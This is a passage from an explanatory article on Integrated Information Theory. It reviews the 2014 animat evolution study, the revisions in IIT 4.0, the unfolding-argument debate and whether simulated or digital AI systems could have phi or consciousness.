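where p(x) is the probability of state x in the intact network and q(x) is its probability after the cut. The earth mover's distance takes account of all the probability that has to move, whereas the new measure depends on the single state for which this product is largest.

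IIT 4.0 also has two quantities for a whole system. System phi is the loss from cutting the system at its weakest point. Big phi is now a sum over the system's concepts, renamed "distinctions", and the overlaps between them. The theory is still changing, and *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) uses a further revision of the measure.

He and colleagues found that system phi can jump after a tiny change to a network. In IIT 4.0, system phi is the total loss from the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection. If two cuts are almost tied and sever different numbers of connections, a small change to the network can switch which cut is used. In one network of four elements, phi is 1.13 bits at an exact tie and falls to 0.33 bits if one element becomes even slightly less reliable, though the network's full structure of distinctions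 and overlaps hardly changes. In a search of about 400 random networks, they found 849 such jumps, nearly all of which changed phi by at least a quarter.

Their networks were noisy, unlike the deterministic animats of 2014, so jumps may be more or less common in animats. Strictly feed-forward networks still have a phi of zero. But averages as close together as those in the 2023 replication might rank differently under IIT 4.0.

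In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2024), Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, none of whom worked on the original study, compared four measures of integrated information in the same agents. One was in the style of IIT 2.0, one came from IIT 3.0 and two came from IIT 4.0. The agents learned during their lifetimes to steer around a racetrack without touching the walls, and the researchers measured integration within each agent's internal model of its surroundings. Agents that predicted their observations better tended to have more integrated information, but only on some of the measures. The link was weak in some cases and stronger for larger models.

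Work on living neurons suggests that integration might not keep rising with performance. In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025), a measure similar to phi tracked how much cultured brain cells were updating their "beliefs" about their inputs, and did not directly reflect how well the cells performed. The paper's speculative explanation is that integration rises and then falls as a network organises itself, and that the animats in the 2023 replication were still at the stage where integration rises.

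No independent group appears to have repeated the 2014 experiment itself, and nobody seems to have published a recalculation of its results with IIT 4.0. The results for the 2023 animats could be recalculated without evolving new ones, because Olesen and colleagues put their code and simulated data online and software is available for both versions of the theory.

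## What does the study say about consciousness in artificial agents?

In the 2014 paper, Albantakis and colleagues write that, to the extent that IIT is correct, a rise in phi among animats in complex environments would provide "a plausible account of why and how consciousness evolved".

The inference from phi to consciousness comes entirely from IIT. If phi had not risen, IIT would have lost one explanation of how consciousness evolved, but this would not have affected its central claim.

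Even if IIT is right, it does not explain what experience is for. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, compare this to physics, which does not explain what mass is for. In their view, natural selection favours integrated brains because these brains do more with few elements, and consciousness comes with the integration.

The result also gives no reason to prefer IIT to its rivals. Albantakis and Tononi (2021) point out in *What we are is more than what we do* that feedback is necessary for consciousness under other theories too. Supporters of any of those theories could cite the animats just as well without mentioning phi.

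### How later papers cite the study

In their 2014 preprint, *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, Tononi and Koch cite only the maze animats and credit IIT with explaining "why consciousness is adaptive". In the published version, they add the block-catching animats and soften the phrase to "can be adaptive".

The published article fairly includes the condition that the 2014 result applies when elements and connections are limited. But its conclusion that natural selection "gives rise to organisms with high" phi goes far beyond the evidence. The 2014 animats were simulated agents, not organisms, their highest phi in any single state was 4.125, and modular brains solved two of the four tasks perfectly.

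Tononi and Koch also write that the better adapted a maze animat is, the higher its phi. Their 2013 study with Joshi found this only for the minimum level of phi.

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, stays closer to the original. She presents the animat experiments as a possible explanation, "grounded in IIT", of why complex conscious systems evolved and why consciousness and intelligence go together in living things. But she lists Fischer and colleagues' experiment among those in which phi increased, without mentioning that most of their animats with the best sensors had a phi of zero.

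The boldest use of the 2014 study is a brief remark in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) that there are reasons to think function and experience go together in humans because of evolutionary pressure. The paper cites only the 2014 study for this. The study can suggest such a pressure, but it contains no evidence about humans.

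### Two animats with the same score

If consciousness and intelligence only tend to go together, there should be cases where they don't. In her 2017 essay *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis uses two animats with perfect scores in Task 1, one modular and one integrated, to illustrate how this could happen.

She asks whether either animat has goals. An observer can describe both perfectly as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, but this was the rule the experimenters used for selection. The description would fit any animat with a perfect score, so it can't show whether the goal means anything to the animat.

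She next considers whether the goal might be represented somewhere in the brain. One measure of representation is

$$R=H(E:M\mid S)$$

which is the information that the brain's internal states M share with features of the environment E, beyond what the sensors S already provide. A camera scores zero, since it only copies what is in front of it. In a similar block-catching task, even animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits. Albantakis has a more basic objection to the measure, which is that an outside observer has to choose the features. A correlation between brain and block is informative to the researcher, whether or not the brain makes any use of it.

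She therefore looks for goals in how the brain's mechanisms affect one another. In the integrated brain, the two hidden elements constrain each other, so they form a unit whose border does not depend on an observer. She calls such a unit causally autonomous. In the modular brain, any border around a group of elements would be arbitrary, so there is no unit that could have a goal.

Albantakis considers integration necessary for goals but far from sufficient. She does not conclude that the integrated animat has goals, since its few concepts could at best specify something like "this way, not that way" or "same" and "different". She thinks goals would require an enormous number of mechanisms, and that people see intentions in animats because of how their own brains work.

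The two animats are wired differently, but the claim that only one of them is autonomous depends on her definition of autonomy as having a maximum of phi. Someone who rejects IIT could accept her whole account of the wiring and still deny that it has any bearing on goals.

If IIT is right, equally intelligent agents can differ in whether they are conscious. The two animats are equally intelligent if intelligence means success at the task. But if their brains were physically built, the integrated one would be conscious to a tiny degree and the modular one would not be conscious at all.

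### The unfolding argument

Critics cite the same kind of pair as a reason to reject the theory. Doerig and colleagues published this objection in 2019 as the unfolding argument. Hanson and Walker (2020) explain in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* that the argument starts from the fact that a feed-forward system with zero phi can behave exactly like a conscious system with feedback.

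If someone replaced a person's brain with its feed-forward equivalent, the person would answer every question as before, including questions about what she was seeing and feeling. According to IIT, she would no longer be conscious, but no experimenter could detect the change from her responses. The critics conclude that feedback cannot be necessary to explain the data about consciousness, since the data would be the same without it. If they are right, no behavioural test could support phi as a measure of consciousness.

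Albantakis's two animats are only a loose example of equivalent systems, because they have the same score but need not make the same movements. Tononi and Koch had already published an exact example in 2015, with two circuits that give the same outputs for the same inputs. One has feedback, 17 concepts and a phi of 0.76, while the other is feed-forward and has no concepts and no phi. They also accepted that a feed-forward system could behave just like a human for a limited number of time steps and have no experience at all, which would make it a "perfect" zombie. The two sides therefore agree that equivalent systems are possible, at least in principle, but disagree about what this implies.

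IIT's defenders reply that behaviour is not the only evidence. Albantakis objects that the unfolding argument does not allow first-person experience to validate a report. A healthy adult who reports seeing red can confirm the report from her own experience, but the feed-forward replacement has no experience to draw on. Tononi and Koch likewise want to test the theory on their own consciousness first, by checking whether phi collapses under anaesthesia or in dreamless sleep, before extending it to other people, animals and machines. Ellia's doctoral thesis, *IIT an empirically testable solution to the mind body problem*, argues that the critics' idea of science is too strict to be useful.

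The problem with this reply is that a researcher's colleagues learn of her experience only through what she tells them, even if she is certain of it herself. Her feed-forward replacement would tell them the same thing with the same conviction. The disagreement comes down to whether private certainty can count as scientific evidence, and whether a theory that works well for human brains can be trusted about systems that are built differently.

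Evolving more animats would not settle the dispute over phi. Nobody has an independent way to know whether an animat is conscious, so a correlation between phi and fitness can't show that phi measures consciousness, even if it does in humans.

### Simulated networks and physical hardware

Even if IIT is true, it does not imply that the animats with high phi were slightly conscious while the 2014 experiment was running.

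Albantakis and colleagues calculated phi as if the elements of each animat's brain were physical parts that act on one another. According to IIT, a physical circuit with the same elements and wiring would have the same phi. But the animats existed only as data in an ordinary computer, which ran a program to work out each brain's next state.

IIT assigns phi to physical things. Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated massive star, which does not bend space-time around the computer running the simulation. The computer itself is physical and may have some phi, but measuring it would require analysing the computer's transistors and their connections. They suspected that the computer would break up into many tiny complexes, because each component in a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs.

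In their preprint, they explicitly conclude that a simulation and its simulated phi are both virtual. In both versions of the article, they describe the maze animats as having "(simulated) integrated information". They omit "simulated" from the sentence about the block-catching animats, although it applies equally to them.

According to IIT, a running animat with a phi of 1.13 is therefore no more conscious than one with a phi of zero on the same machine. This does not undermine the argument about evolution, because real brains are physical networks, and the simulation estimates how much phi a physical network with a given wiring would have.

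### A computer that simulates four elements

Researchers had suspected for years that computers break up into tiny complexes, but they had no worked example. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024) provided one. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Albantakis, Koch and Tononi, designed a very simple computer that simulates a small integrated network, then calculated phi for both the computer and the network. Marshall and colleagues give the details in their 2025 paper.

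The network has four binary elements, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117, arranged like those of a standard computer with a stored program, and it works as follows:

- Four data registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S.
- Other registers hold the program, which encodes the state that follows each possible state of the network.
- A multiplexer, a device that selects one of several inputs, uses the current state to find the next one in the program.
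- Buffers hold the new state until a clock lets the data registers change.

The computer needs eight updates for each step of the network. Apart from this delay, the two go through the same sequence of states for as long as they run.

The four-element network and the computer have very different causal structures. The network forms a single complex, with a high big phi for its size. The computer as a whole has a system phi of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a big phi of 6 or less. These are IIT 4.0 values, so they cannot be compared with the phi of the 2014 animats.

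The researchers then had the computer simulate a different network. The new network had a very different causal structure from the first, but the computer's own structure stayed simple and much the same. The computer's phi depends on how its parts are connected, and changing the program does not change those connections.

IIT also allows several small elements to count as one larger element if this gives a higher phi. Marshall and colleagues report that the simulated network does not reappear when the computer's elements are grouped this way, so the grouping does not support the claim that the software is conscious. The computer's natural larger units do not correspond to the functions it performs, and its signals pass through bottlenecks that prevent a large complex from forming.

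This is strong evidence about what IIT implies for one small computer, but Marshall and colleagues extend it to real machines by argument rather than calculation. They point out that the design could be enlarged to simulate any system, and argue that the bottlenecks would remain at any size. Modern processors have many parts working in parallel, and nobody can calculate phi exactly for one.

If IIT is right, each of the computer's 24 complexes still has a trace of consciousness. But the theory rules out a single experience that belongs to the computer as a whole or resembles that of the network it simulates.

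### Positions on digital AI

IIT's supporters have held much the same view of digital computers since the time of the animat study. The abstract of *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, a 2014 conference tutorial that covered both IIT and simulated evolution, concluded that computers "would experience next to nothing", even if they behaved exactly like humans or ran faithful simulations of a human brain. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) added that computers might soon answer questions and pursue apparent goals as people do, but that they would have no goals of their own and nothing would mean anything to them.

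This view rests on two separate arguments. The first is that feed-forward networks, including those used in deep learning, have a phi of zero, which is why Tononi and Koch call them zombies. The second is that when a model runs as software, phi depends on the chips. Adding feedback to such a model would not by itself make it conscious, because it would be in the same position as a model without feedback running on the same kind of computer.

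Marshall and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what they have established. In one place they conclude that standard digital computers do not give rise to consciousness, however sophisticated their functions. In another they claim only that a computer's functions do not make it conscious, and leave open whether the way some computers are built could. Their evidence supports the second claim better.

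None of these researchers thinks consciousness requires living tissue. Albantakis and Tononi accept that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a human brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a human. Marshall and colleagues propose to calculate phi for neuromorphic computers, whose physical circuits imitate networks of neurons, and later for quantum computers. Neuromorphic computers lack the bottlenecks of ordinary ones, which makes a large complex more plausible but phi much harder to calculate. An integrated animat brain built into such hardware might have real phi, unlike a simulated one.

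The main opposing view is computational functionalism, which holds that performing the right computations on any hardware is enough for consciousness. On this view, Findlay and colleagues' result is no reason to deny that a computer is conscious, and may even be a reason to doubt IIT. Koch, writing in Scientific American, acknowledges that the two dominant theories of consciousness reach opposite conclusions about engineered systems. Marshall and colleagues call functionalism an assumption, which is fair, but IIT also assumes that experience is identical to causal structure.

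The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to IIT by describing a system with enormous phi and almost no intelligence. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he recounts that IIT appears to imply that a simple error-correcting circuit, if it were large enough, would be far more conscious than a human. Tononi answered with a 14-page rebuttal subtitled "the conscious grid". The animat study doesn't help resolve this dispute. Its animats were tiny and selected for performance, so a correlation between their phi and fitness is little evidence about a large circuit designed to do one simple thing.

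Erik Hoel, who helped develop IIT as Tononi's doctoral student, now rejects both camps' reasoning. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that theories based on causal structure and theories based on function both fail basic requirements for a scientific theory. He agrees with IIT's supporters that today's language models are not conscious, but his reason is that they lack continual learning, which he argues consciousness requires. In *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, a post on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, he adds that probably none of the current theories is correct. By his criterion, the 2014 animats would not be conscious even if someone built them as physical circuits, because they do not learn during their lives.
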